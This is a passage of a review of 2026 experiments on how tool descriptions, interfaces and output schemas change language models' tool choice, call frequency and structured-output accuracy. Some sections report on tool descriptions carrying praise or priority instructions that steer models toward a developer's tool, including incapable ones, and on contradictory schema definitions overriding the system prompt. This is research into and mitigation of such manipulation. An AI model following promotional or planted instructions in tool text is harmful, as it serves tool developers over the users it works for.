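A direct test would give both tools the same schema and equally plausible names, list them in both orders, and try the assertive sentences and the authority claims on the same models. If GPT-5.4 then picked the tool with the authority claims more often, the unrelated name would explain its low figures in the third row. If only the assertive sentences changed its choices, they would be the stronger kind of wording. If neither did, GPT-5.4 would be less affected by both kinds of wording than GPT-4.1.

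### Whether it is a mistake to pick the better-sounding tool

Arguably, none of this is a fault. If two tools look the same except that one is described as actively maintained, the model still has to pick one, and a sensible person might well pick the maintained one.

The objection is stronger than it looks, because a very weak clue can justify a very strong preference. Suppose half of all tools have active maintainers, and authors put the claim on 60% of the maintained tools and 50% of the abandoned ones. A tool with the claim then has a maintainer with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%, and a tool without it with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. Someone who wants a maintained tool and has no other information should pick the one with the claim every time, not just 55% of the time. A ratio of 11 to 1 therefore doesn't prove irrationality.

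The argument holds only if the claim carries some information, though. Anyone can easily add such a sentence to a description, and anyone who knows that models respond to it has a reason to do so. Once developers of abandoned tools use it as often as everyone else, it carries no information. Faghih and colleagues trace the problem to descriptions having no fixed connection to what a tool does, and suggest basing the choice on records of how tools have performed in past use. The argument also doesn't cover claims of priority. A sentence that tells the model to use this tool first isn't evidence of quality, and a model that complies is following an instruction from the tool's developer.

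Wang's experiments test whether models treat claims as evidence. In both GPT-5.4 models, a specification that someone could check, such as a forecast grid of 9 km, raised a tool's share by about as much as a single superlative, such as "world-class". If the models treated claims as evidence, we might expect the specification to count for more. This isn't conclusive, since the model can't check either claim during the trial, and a user who only wants tomorrow's weather may not care about grid size.

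The objection assumed that only the praise distinguished the tools, so it is weaker in cases where praise competes with a relevant fact. Wang praised a tool that could not fulfil the request. When the obstacle was the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked that tool, with or without the praise. When the obstacle was a number, praise raised the incapable tool's share from 16% to 51% in GPT-5.4-nano and from 0% to 21% in GPT-5.4-mini. With a 300 MB file to handle, GPT-5.4-nano chose a praised tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials. It chose the same tool in half of trials without the praise, so it was already poor at this comparison. Wang split the results by type of obstacle only after seeing the data, and the numerical cases come from few applications.

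Tools can also differ in ways the model may be unable to see. In the misbinding study, two tools with the same text belonged to different providers, and the user wanted one of them. Claude Sonnet 5 asked for clarification or left the provider open in 94% of those trials. That seems right when the choice matters to the user and the text doesn't show which tool to use, although it would be tiresome for routine requests such as weather forecasts. Wang's models couldn't do this because the set-up forced them to call a tool.

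Relevant facts in a tool's description can improve a model's choices. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested descriptions that state how much access a tool has and what it costs to use. With these descriptions, models less often escalated too early to a tool with more access than they needed. The rate fell by 19.3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-397B, 12.9 in DeepSeek-v3.2 and 3.3 in GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated too early in only 1.5% of cases even without them.

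Wang proposes separating the facts in a tool's description from the advertising. With the capabilities and limits in structured fields and no sales text, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 88% of the numerical cases, up from 49% with praise in ordinary prose. Prose without praise reached 84%, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. When the sales text stayed next to the fields, the figure was 75%, and GPT-5.4-mini did no better than with prose. Warning the model had less effect. In the exploratory trials, a system prompt saying that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label on the listing lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in every model except DeepSeek-V3.

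## Experiments on whether and how a model uses a tool

When two tools can do the same job, wording affects which one the model calls. But often only one available tool is suitable, and the model can also answer without it. The text around the tool can then change call frequency, the share of tasks in which the model calls at least one tool.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests six open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on questions about molecules, graphs (networks of linked nodes), written music, financial tables and mathematics. Most of the study keeps the tool description fixed and varies the user's wording, with five versions of each question that ask for the same thing and never mention tools. For the molecule questions, one version ends "Reply with a single letter" and another ends "Output just the letter of the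 best candidate". A smaller test on three models varies the tool description and its position.

One question asks how many atoms other than hydrogen a molecule contains, and one of the tools returns this number. Under four of the five wordings, Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms in prose, reached its token limit without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's result in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

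The researchers ran the same questions under several conditions to separate the steps that could cause such differences. In some, the model had no tools and either answered at once or reasoned first. In others, it could call tools by writing a line of text, and the tools either worked normally or always returned "no information". In one condition, the prompt already contained the tool's result, so the model didn't need to call the tool.

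Their main measure, wording spread, is calculated for pairs of models. For each wording, they took the difference between the two models' accuracies. The spread is the gap between the largest and smallest of these differences. If one model leads by 0.10 under one wording and trails by 0.05 under another, the spread is at least 0.15. On molecules, the median spread was 0.17 with tools and 0.02 with the result supplied. The comparison was therefore unstable because the models had to obtain the information themselves, not because of the information itself.

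Tools still raised every model's accuracy on the molecule questions by 0.23 to 0.56 compared with answering immediately. But with tools, the wording changed which model scored higher in 4 of the 15 pairs by a clear margin, which didn't happen in any pair without tools.

### Call frequency and accuracy

A model's accuracy under a given wording depends on how often it calls a tool and how well it does with and without a call:

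accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀).

Here c is the call frequency, a₁ is the accuracy in runs with at least one call, and a₀ is the accuracy in runs without a call. Suppose, for illustration, that a₀ = 0.45 and a₁ = 0.99. If one wording leads the model to call the tool in 60% of runs, its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.774. If another wording leads it to call the tool in every run, its accuracy is 0.99, which is over 20 points higher even though the model is no better at chemistry.

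Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use this identity to split each change in accuracy into two parts. They compare a wording with the average over all five, marked here with a star, and attribute to call frequency the amount

C = (c − c\*) × ½[(a₁ − a₀) + (a₁\* − a₀\*)].

The rest of the change comes from changes in accuracy within the runs that have a call and within the runs that don't. In the invented example, suppose the average call frequency is 0.8 and the two accuracies are the same under every wording. The average accuracy is then 0.882. For the wording with c = 0.6, C is −0.2 × 0.54 = −0.108, which is the whole difference between that wording's accuracy of 0.774 and the average.

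The researchers compared pairs of models and calculated how much of the variation in their accuracy difference was accounted for by the difference in C. The share was 0.94 on molecules, 0.75 on graphs and 0.57 on music, but below 0.1 on tables and mathematics. The molecule and graph tools return the answer itself, and models that called a molecule tool were right at least 97% of the time. The table and mathematics tools return values that the model still has to combine, so calling them does much less to determine whether the answer is right.

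The difference a₁ − a₀ isn't the causal effect of a call, because the runs with and without calls may involve different questions. A model might skip the call when a question looks easy. Stronger evidence comes from a further test, in which the researchers replaced some of the molecule tools' results with wrong options. Three models still called the tools about as often, and how often they called varied about as much between wordings. Relative to answering at once, tools widened the spread in 10 of 12 comparisons when their results were correct, but in none when half the results were wrong. The identity predicts this, because when a call is right only about half the time, a₁ is close to a₀ and c hardly matters.

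Some of the variation in calling arises because a model that takes "Respond with only the option letter" literally has no room to write a tool call. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model that the researchers tested separately, called a tool in at most 3% of runs under that wording and in at least 61% under each of the others. When the researchers ended all five wordings with the same sentence, it called a tool in every run. This change had much less effect on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The wordings that led to more calls also differed across the six models, so an evaluator can't solve the problem by dropping one bad wording.

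### Rewriting and moving the tool description

In the main study, the tool description is a short paragraph placed before the question. For molecules, it lists six tools and what each returns, shows how to write a call, and allows up to six calls, but gives no advice on when to call. The researchers also tried two other descriptions of the same tools on three models. The table gives the average call frequency on molecules, with the range across wordings (highest minus lowest) in parentheses.

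| Tool description | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 (0.43) | 0.50 (0.27) | 0.89 (0.22) |
| Second | 0.97 (0.07) | 0.94 (0.06) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Third | 0.88 (0.34) | 0.64 (0.30) | 0.98 (0.11) |

These effects come from wording alone, since the tools and the call format stayed the same. Phi-4 called a tool nearly twice as often with the second description as with the original. In the main study, it answered 75% of the molecule questions correctly. If its accuracy when it calls a tool and its accuracy when it doesn't both stayed the same, the identity implies that the second description would raise that score to about 95%.

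The second description also made the models much less sensitive to the user's wording, and tools no longer widened the spread in any of the 12 comparisons. With the third description, tools still widened it in nine. On graphs, too, both new descriptions made all three models call tools more often.

The position of the description also mattered. The researchers moved it from in front of the question into the system turn, which holds the system prompt. Qwen3-8B then called a tool on every molecule question, so the user's wording no longer made a difference. Llama-3.1-8B became more sensitive to the wording, and its range across wordings widened from 0.22 to 0.52.

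The researchers also tested the models' native interface, in which a call is a separate structured message. With this interface, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called a tool every time on molecules, much as the first two did with the second description. The interface was less reliable on other tasks. Qwen3-8B's range on mathematics grew from 0.09 with text calls to 0.60 with native ones, and Mistral-Small-24B's range on tables grew from 0.29 to 0.63.

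All of these ranges depend on the five wordings used. When the researchers added five more for three models, the median spread of a pair on the molecule questions nearly tripled. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, since the Qwen3 models with 14 billion or more parameters called a tool under almost every wording on the molecule, graph and music questions. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the older Qwen2.5-72B had the widest range.

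### When a call makes the answer worse

A description that makes a model call tools more often is an improvement only if the calls help. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested models on questions about tables, every model did worse with tools than when it reasoned without them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.55 without tools and 0.22 with them. It scored 0.19 with tools that returned no information, so most of the loss came from the process of calling tools rather than from misleading results. Four of the models often kept calling the empty tools until they reached the call limit.

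Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran each question both without a tool and with a required tool call. This avoids the weakness of a₁ − a₀, which compares scores on different questions. They tested seven models with web search and a calculator. On requests to describe a named thing, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when required to search. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of the requests and again scored 0.85. Searching only where search helped would have given 0.94, although nobody can know in advance which requests those are. On short factual questions, requiring search lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.65 to 0.57.

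One of their examples shows how search can make an answer less accurate. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue". Without search, it described the colour, and every claim in its answer was correct. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. With these in its input, the model wrote about football, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

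In the same study, the researchers added a price and a total budget to the search tool's description. When the description also gave the number of calls left, most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still tended to exceed the budget. When the models had to work out that number themselves, none controlled how many calls it made. Most models also gained slightly more from searching when the description didn't mention a price. Stating a price can therefore change how often a model searches without making it better at deciding which searches are worth the money.

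### The same actions through different tools

Developers can also change the interface without changing the available actions, by changing how they divide the actions into tools, what form a call takes, and what it returns. For example, a coding agent could edit a file through a general command line or through a tool that only replaces text.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir et al., 2026) compared six such arrangements. Three models each made ten attempts at each of 65 software problems under every arrangement, for a total of 11,700 attempts. The first arrangement, the baseline, offered only bash, a standard command line. The second added small tools to bash for searching, viewing, editing and creating files, the third added a search tool that takes questions in plain language, and the fourth added a tool for recording hypotheses. The fifth added a scratchpad for notes, and the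 sixth replaced bash with blocks of Python code. The researchers designed all six to allow similar actions, and each model solved a similar share of the problems under all of them.

The models' consistency differed more. Xu and colleagues measure it as the chance that several attempts at the same problem all succeed. If a model solves a problem in 8 of 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain no failure, so its consistency over five attempts is 0.22. Adding the small tools improved consistency in all three models. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest, the chance of nine successes out of nine rose from 0.020 to 0.094, which is the paper's headline 4.7-fold improvement. With 30 attempts per problem, it rose from 0.027 to 0.087, or about threefold. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained a few points at most.

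The weakest model, Qwen3-Coder, may have gained most because the small tools prevented many of its errors. Its broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per attempt and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Calls with a wrong target, such as a file that didn't exist, rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the stricter tools reported mistakes that bash had let pass. The two stronger models rarely made broken edits or malformed commands even in bash. For them, the small tools mainly split up work they would have combined in one command, and the text they had to read grew by 20%.

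Python blocks, by contrast, reduced the number of steps because they let a model combine several operations in one step. Sonnet 4.5's average fell from 80 steps to 55, and the other two models also took fewer steps. The scratchpad and the hypothesis tool had little effect. Models mostly used the scratchpad to write down reasoning that they also produced without it.

The plain-language search tool led all three models to read more of the relevant files, but also more irrelevant ones. This comparison is less controlled than the others because a second copy of the model runs the tool's searches. The second copy has no commands that the first lacks, but it does extra work, which may explain some of the broader reading.

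In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) held the actions fixed more strictly. They generated MCP-style tools and a set of typed commands from a single list of actions, and used the same program to carry out the model's choices. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with the tools and 56.7 with the commands. On a simulated shopping site, it scored higher with the tools, 64.4 compared with 59.5. The interface also changed the mix of valid actions the model took on the shopping site. With the tools, the share of clicks was six percentage points higher than with the commands, and the share of searches was six points lower.

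In some of the failures, the model chose a valid action but wrote it down incorrectly. Shi and colleagues built a controller that first asks the model to choose an action, then keeps that choice fixed while the model corrects the call. The controller raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in all six combinations of task and interface, by up to nine points.

The largest differences on newer models come from *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on simulated office work with either bash alone or a fixed set of specialised tools. The models scored about 22 to 25 percentage points higher with bash on one benchmark and 5 to 7 points higher on the other. However, the two setups did not allow the same actions, because bash can run any program while the specialised tools can do only what their developers provided for.

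Another condition in the same study helps separate the two explanations. The models wrote short programs that could use only the specialised tools, so the form of a call changed while the set of tools stayed the same. Opus 4.8 gained eight points on the first benchmark, but the other three scores stayed level or fell slightly. Much of bash's advantage in these scores therefore probably came from what it can do, although combining calls in a program cut token use by 15% to 57%.

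An interface can affect a model's work only if the model uses it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes 21 runs in which agents had a working MCP server for GitHub, a site that hosts code repositories, but could also reach the repository in other ways. Six runs used only the MCP tools, six used only the command line, six used both and three used no tools. Telling the agents to use the interface provided made little difference. Removing the credentials for the alternative route worked better. In a later experiment that did this, all 25 command-line runs with recorded calls used only the command line.

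### Schemas compared with prose

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether it makes a difference if a tool's rules are stated in prose or in a JSON schema. They wrote one set of rules for each tool and generated both versions from it. A third condition used the schema and also returned detailed messages about any invalid field. The tasks involved diagnosing software faults within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

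This pilot tested only Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, which solved none of the tasks under any condition. With the schema, its invalid calls fell from an average of 5.39 per run to 3.72, while valid but useless calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The detailed error messages changed neither average.

These two changes are linked, because only a valid call can count as valid but useless. With prose, the model also made an average of 0.54 valid calls per run that failed when the program ran them, and with the schema it made none. The three kinds of failure total 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with the schema, out of an average limit of seven steps. The schema improved the form of the calls, but the model wasted nearly all its steps either way. Tests on a model this weak can't show whether better-formed calls would lead to more solved tasks.

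In *HEPToolBench 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested a wider range of models on requests to set up particle physics simulations. The models either wrote the simulation software's own commands or filled in JSON fields, which ordinary code then turned into commands. Across 42 model set-ups and five matched requests, 21 of 210 results were fully correct when the models wrote commands, compared with 159 of 210 when they filled in JSON.

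The scoring favoured JSON because the scorer ignored stray formatting around JSON answers but not around commands. Singh and Vempati rescored 17 of the set-ups with equal tolerance, and JSON still led by 72 of 85 to 11 of 85. Structure therefore had a large effect, but the schema is only part of it. The code also supplied the notation, so the models no longer had to remember, for instance, that the software writes the antitop quark as `t~`.

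By contrast, in *Natural Language Tools* (2025), the accuracy of models' tool choices rose from 69.1% to 87.5% when they chose in ordinary language instead of writing structured calls. The new method also made choosing a tool a separate step, so the gain may not come from dropping the structured format. This result is compatible with the physics software result if models do better when they have to write less exact notation while deciding what to do. Both the JSON fields in the physics software and the ordinary language used here reduced the amount of such notation.

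## Experiments on instructions placed inside output schemas

A developer who wants a model to sort messages into categories can define those categories in the system prompt, in the user's message, or in the output schema, as the description of the field that holds the category. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, describes a real classification task in which the definitions were in the schema and the model kept putting short keyword inputs into a category meant only for full questions. Rewriting the definition did not help, but moving the same text into the system prompt improved the results immediately.

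### The same definitions in three places

Lin then tested the effect of location with 48 short workplace messages. The task was to classify each message by the structure of its argument: a conclusion followed by a reason, a reason followed by a conclusion, a conclusion with no reason, or a reason that leaves the conclusion unstated. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load" belongs to the first category. Lin named the categories `tomil`, `varek`, `selmo` and `drava`, so that a model could learn what they meant only from the definitions. Each category had 12 messages, so guessing should score about 25%.

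The test covered six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four were run both with reasoning (hidden working before the answer) off and with it set to medium, making ten configurations in total. Without definitions, nine of the ten scored between 21% and 33%. GPT-4.1 scored 46%, but in the run Lin examined it used only two of the four labels, in a way that happened to suit the test set.

The table gives the percentage of messages each configuration classified correctly when the same definitions were put in different places. The last column comes from a second test, in which the system prompt had the right definitions and the field description had wrong ones.

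| Model | Reasoning | Field description | User prompt | System prompt | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | off | 77.1 | 74.6 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 80.0 | 68.3 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 53.8 | 58.8 | 52.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.9 | 78.3 | 83.8 | 65.8 |
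| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 100 | 96.3 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 94.2 |

All ten configurations scored far higher with definitions in the field description than with no definitions, so they all used them. But with reasoning off, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 11 to 13 points higher when the definitions were in the system prompt instead. In the other eight configurations, moving the definitions changed the score by less than two points. Five of those eight scored close to 100% with the definitions in either place, so the task was too easy to reveal a gap. Among these eight, only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored low enough for a larger gap to show.

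The gap in the two GPT models may be due at least partly to the JSON format of the definitions rather than their location. In a control condition, Lin kept the definitions in the system prompt but wrote them as JSON instead of prose. GPT-5.4 then scored 78.8%, about the same as with the definitions in the schema, and GPT-4.1 scored 82.9%. Lin calls the effect of formatting minor, but it is as large as the placement gap in GPT-5.4 and about half as large in GPT-4.1.

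Lin ran each condition five times, and the scores hardly changed between runs. But every run used the same 48 messages, so this consistency is little evidence of how the models would do on other messages. GPT-4.1's gap of 12.5 points is a difference of six messages. If we treat its two scores as independent samples, the gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a different set of messages could produce a much smaller gap.

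### Definitions that contradict the system prompt

In the conflict test, Lin swapped the definitions in the field description so that each label had another category's definition. The swapped text was as fluent as the original. If a model treats field descriptions only as notes on format, its score should be the same as with the system prompt alone.

Scores changed little for GPT-4.1, which lost three points, and GPT-5.4, which stayed at 100% with reasoning on and gained 2.5 points with it off. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, fell from 52.5% to 7.1%.

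This score shows that Haiku followed the wrong definitions and wasn't just confused by the contradiction. A confused model that guessed would be right about 25% of the time. To score far below that, a model has to systematically avoid the right label, as it would if it followed the swapped definitions. A model that applied them perfectly would score zero.

Haiku labeled only about half of the messages correctly when it had the correct definitions. If it had applied the wrong definitions equally well, and its mistakes had been spread evenly over the other three labels, a third of those mistakes would have been right by accident, for a score of 0.475 / 3, or about 16%. The actual score was lower, so there is little sign that the correct definitions in the system prompt had any influence.

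GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3% with reasoning off and to 75.8% with it on. It had used the definitions perfectly from either the schema or the system prompt, so it may have followed the schema on about a quarter of the messages and the system prompt on the rest. This explanation is less certain than in Haiku's case because the score is well above chance. Lin reports the models' accuracy but not which wrong labels they chose, so some errors may have had another cause.

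The newest of the three GPT models was therefore the most affected. It had also scored 100% in every placement, so a developer who tested only placement would have concluded that placement made no difference. Reasoning helped little. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better with reasoning on, and Sonnet 4.6 lost 20 points with it on and 18 with it off. Opus 4.8 lost five to seven points.

Lin's main practical advice is to write each definition once and generate every copy from that text, because the worst failures came from two copies that disagreed. Otherwise, a developer who corrects a definition in the system prompt but forgets the schema could create such a conflict without seeing an error. Lin also recommends putting definitions in the system prompt by default and suggests running both tests, which takes fewer than 100 calls, on any model before relying on it. The conflict test doesn't determine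 which text a model should follow, only which one it does.

Haiku's score fell by more than five standard errors by the same rough calculation, which is too much for the choice of messages to explain. But the test was extreme because every definition in the schema was wrong. A real schema is more likely to contain one outdated definition or a loose paraphrase, and Lin did not measure how much harm that does. The made-up labels also forced the models to depend on definitions. Lin tried many tasks with more intuitive categories, which the models already understood, and they scored near 100% regardless of placement. Further experiments with several fields showed no reliable placement effect in either direction.

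### A field for reasoning before the label

Lin's largest improvement came from adding a required reasoning field to the schema before the label, while the definitions stayed in the field description. The model's reasoning is then already in its context when it chooses the label.

Adding a reasoning field raised GPT-4.1's score from 77.1% to 97.9%, Haiku 4.5's from 53.8% to 77.5%, and that of GPT-5.4 with built-in reasoning off from 80.0% to 100%. All three scored higher than they had with the definitions in the system prompt and no reasoning field. Turning on Sonnet 4.6's built-in reasoning had not helped, but adding the field with that reasoning on raised its score from 81.7% to 99.2%. For GPT-5.4, turning on built-in reasoning raised the score to 100% without the field.

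Lin did not report results for a reasoning field combined with definitions in the system prompt, so the field may improve classification generally rather than make the models pay more attention to the schema. It is also unclear whether the field would have protected Haiku or GPT-5.5 in the conflict test.

*Bad Schemas could break your LLM Structured Outputs* (2024), from the developers of the structured-output library Instructor, described this effect well before Lin's study. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, accuracy was about 33% when the schema had only an `answer` field. Adding a `chain_of_thought` field before it raised accuracy to between 92% and 94%.

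Later work suggests that one reasoning field is often enough. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models hard competition maths problems and asked for answers in JSON. GPT-4o got 56.3% right without a required format, 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field, and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field. The other three models gained less than five points from the reasoning field. Fan specified the format in the prompt but did not enforce it token by token, so those three may have written their working outside the JSON.

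With a much longer schema, which asked for the known values, the approach, and a check on every step, accuracy fell to 55.3% for Haiku 4.5 and 36.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit on reply length. In a separate run, raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased its score from 52.5% to 84.0%. The same change hardly helped GPT-4o-mini, so the limit was not the only problem.

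*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether such losses come from the request for a format or from constrained decoding, by comparing open models on the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, 36 showed it even when the researchers only asked for the format. Letting the model reason first removed most of the loss, but showing it the schema and some examples did not. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when only asked for the format.

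A reasoning field can help in this way only if the model fills it in before the answer. If software sorted the keys alphabetically, `label` would come before `reasoning`, and the model would choose a label first and explain it afterwards. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the API now keeps keys in the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

### Instructions in the keys

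Lin changed only field descriptions, but the wording of schema keys can also change the answer. In an example from Instructor, the schema had a field for the model's working, followed by `potential_final_choices` and `final_choice`. On one problem, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 100, listed four candidates with 100 in second place, and gave its final choice as 2.

Accuracy with these keys was 4.5%. It rose to 95% when the developers replaced "choices" with "answers" in the list's key and renamed the last key `answer`. Elsewhere, the same post lists the original keys with a score of 95%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The printed answer shows how the effect could arise, because the word "choice" led the model to give the answer's position in the list instead of the answer itself.

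Le ran a more systematic experiment on keys, using seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Constrained decoding forced every response to have a reasoning field and an answer field. The reasoning field's key was either `steps` or a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step.

The schema appeared in both the prompt and the decoder, and Le varied the key separately in each. With "key only", the prompt showed `steps` but the decoder made the model write the instruction as the key. With "prompt only", the prompt showed the instruction but the decoder enforced `steps`. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

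| Model | Neither | Key only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 |

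When the instruction appeared only in the enforced key, accuracy rose in five models and fell in two. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost eight points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 12. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for all seven models, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of problems.

The effects of the two places also don't simply add up. Le measures this with the interaction

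Δ = R(both) − R(prompt only) − R(key only) + R(neither),

where R is accuracy. It is zero if the gain from using both equals the sum of the two separate gains. For Qwen2.5-7B it is about −3.9 points, so the second copy of the instruction is partly redundant. For Llama-3.2-3B it is about +17 points. The enforced key lowered this model's accuracy when the prompt showed something else, but the model reached its best score when the two matched.

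That result suggests that some of the harm may have come from disagreement between the prompt and the decoder rather than from the wording of the key, much as disagreement between two texts did the most harm in Lin's study. In the "key only" and "prompt only" conditions, the model saw one key in the prompt and had to write another. Software that builds both copies from the same schema would not produce this mismatch, so for most developers the relevant comparison is between "neither" and "both". Compared with "neither", using the instructional key in both places raised accuracy in six of the seven models, by 3 to 14 points, and lowered it by 2 points in Qwen2.5-3B. The six included both Llama models that had lost accuracy with "key only".

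Le repeated the experiment three times, choosing tokens with some randomness. The effect of "key only" on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B changed from a gain of 6.4 points to a loss of 13.4, while the effects for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed about the same. Adding up Le's average effects shows that the same six models gained again with matching keys, by 3 to 10 points. Le gives no confidence intervals for this comparison, but its direction was more stable than that of "key only".

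The evidence from Math500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, is weaker. "Key only" had a clear effect on just two models, and both lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 4.2 points, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 17.8, although it had gained on GSM8K under the same conditions. "Prompt only" had no clear effect on any model. With matching keys, six models scored 1 to 6 points higher than with `steps` in both places, but most of these differences are small for a test of this size.

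Le compared only two keys, one of which is a full sentence that few developers would use as a field name. All the tasks were maths problems, where step-by-step working is known to help, and the schema had only two fields. The models were also small by current standards. The experiment shows that the wording of a key can change the accuracy of an answer, but not whether `summary` or `overview` would work better in a larger model.

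Some evidence comes from information extraction, where a model copies facts from a text into fields. In *PARSE*, Shrimal, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Amazon that rewrites JSON schemas to suit models. They report that extraction accuracy improved by up to 64.7% on a set of web pages. However, the system also checks each answer and asks the model to try again, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

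### Schemas that appear only in the prompt

Le's decoder ensured that every answer had the required fields. Many applications instead put the schema in the prompt, check the reply, and ask again if it doesn't fit. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) examined 3,997 such attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema: they identified the people and things involved, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. If a reply failed the check, the program sent the model the error message and allowed up to three more attempts.

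The failure rate ranged from 3.5% of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall rate was 28.2%, but Haiku accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without Haiku the rate was 9.3%.

Haiku's failures show that a model can ignore a plain formatting instruction. The system prompt required only JSON, without code fences (the lines of three backticks that mark a block of code), but all 475 of Haiku's first attempts began with a fence. After an error message, 240 of the 475 second attempts passed, and from the third attempt onwards none had a fence.

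Verma found that removing the fences automatically would have fixed only 48% of the 681 fenced replies from Haiku and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the others also had a field that was too long, but the program couldn't read the JSON and reported only that error. Haiku used up its attempts without producing a valid reply in 24 of its 166 runs, and all 24 ended with a field over its length limit.

Stronger wording in the prompt may have reduced the fences. On one set of questions, 49% of Haiku's attempts failed because of a fence with the ordinary prompt, 34% with an emphatic ban, and 25% with examples of right and wrong formatting. But the share of attempts with an overlong field, including those that also had a fence, barely changed, from 38% with the ordinary prompt to 37% with the examples. Verma treats this comparison as exploratory because the prompts ran at different times and on partly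 different questions.

Other models failed differently. In 29 of GPT-4o's 40 failures, the model returned something that looked like the schema itself instead of an answer that fitted it. Sonnet 4.6 mostly exceeded length limits modestly, for example by writing notes of 251 to 315 characters when the schema allowed 250. All 18 of Sonnet's length failures passed when Verma checked the same replies against a schema with higher limits.

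In this study, attempts broke the rules in field descriptions less often than the length limits. Four rules related one field to another, such as the rule that `fact_count` must equal the number of facts in the list. JSON Schema cannot express such rules, so the prompt stated them only in field descriptions. Verma found no violations in the 2,875 attempts that reached these checks. Another rule, about the format of some identifiers, was not in the prompt, and four attempts broke it.

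This supports Lin's finding that models use field descriptions, but it isn't a strong test. The program checked the four rules only if everything else in a reply was valid, so 1,122 of the failed attempts were never checked against them. The rules were also easy to follow. A model can count five facts more reliably than 250 characters. That may explain the difference between the two kinds of rule better than where the schema stated them does.

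Verma did not compare these results with constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that the model's output will always fit the schema, which would remove the fences and the misplaced schema definitions, but the contents could still be wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a schema in the prompt with an enforced one in four models that took orders. Enforcement changed the share of orders with the right meaning by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points, and the only statistically clear change was in Gemma-2-2B, which rose from 0% to 2%. The study recommends that programs not carry out a transaction just because the model's output fits the schema.

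## The quality of real tool descriptions and the effect of rewriting them

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or edited the specification text themselves. Two surveys from February 2026 examined text that developers had published for MCP servers, and both found defects almost everywhere. How much this matters depends on what counts as a defect and what effect fixing it has.

### Scoring 856 descriptions against a rubric

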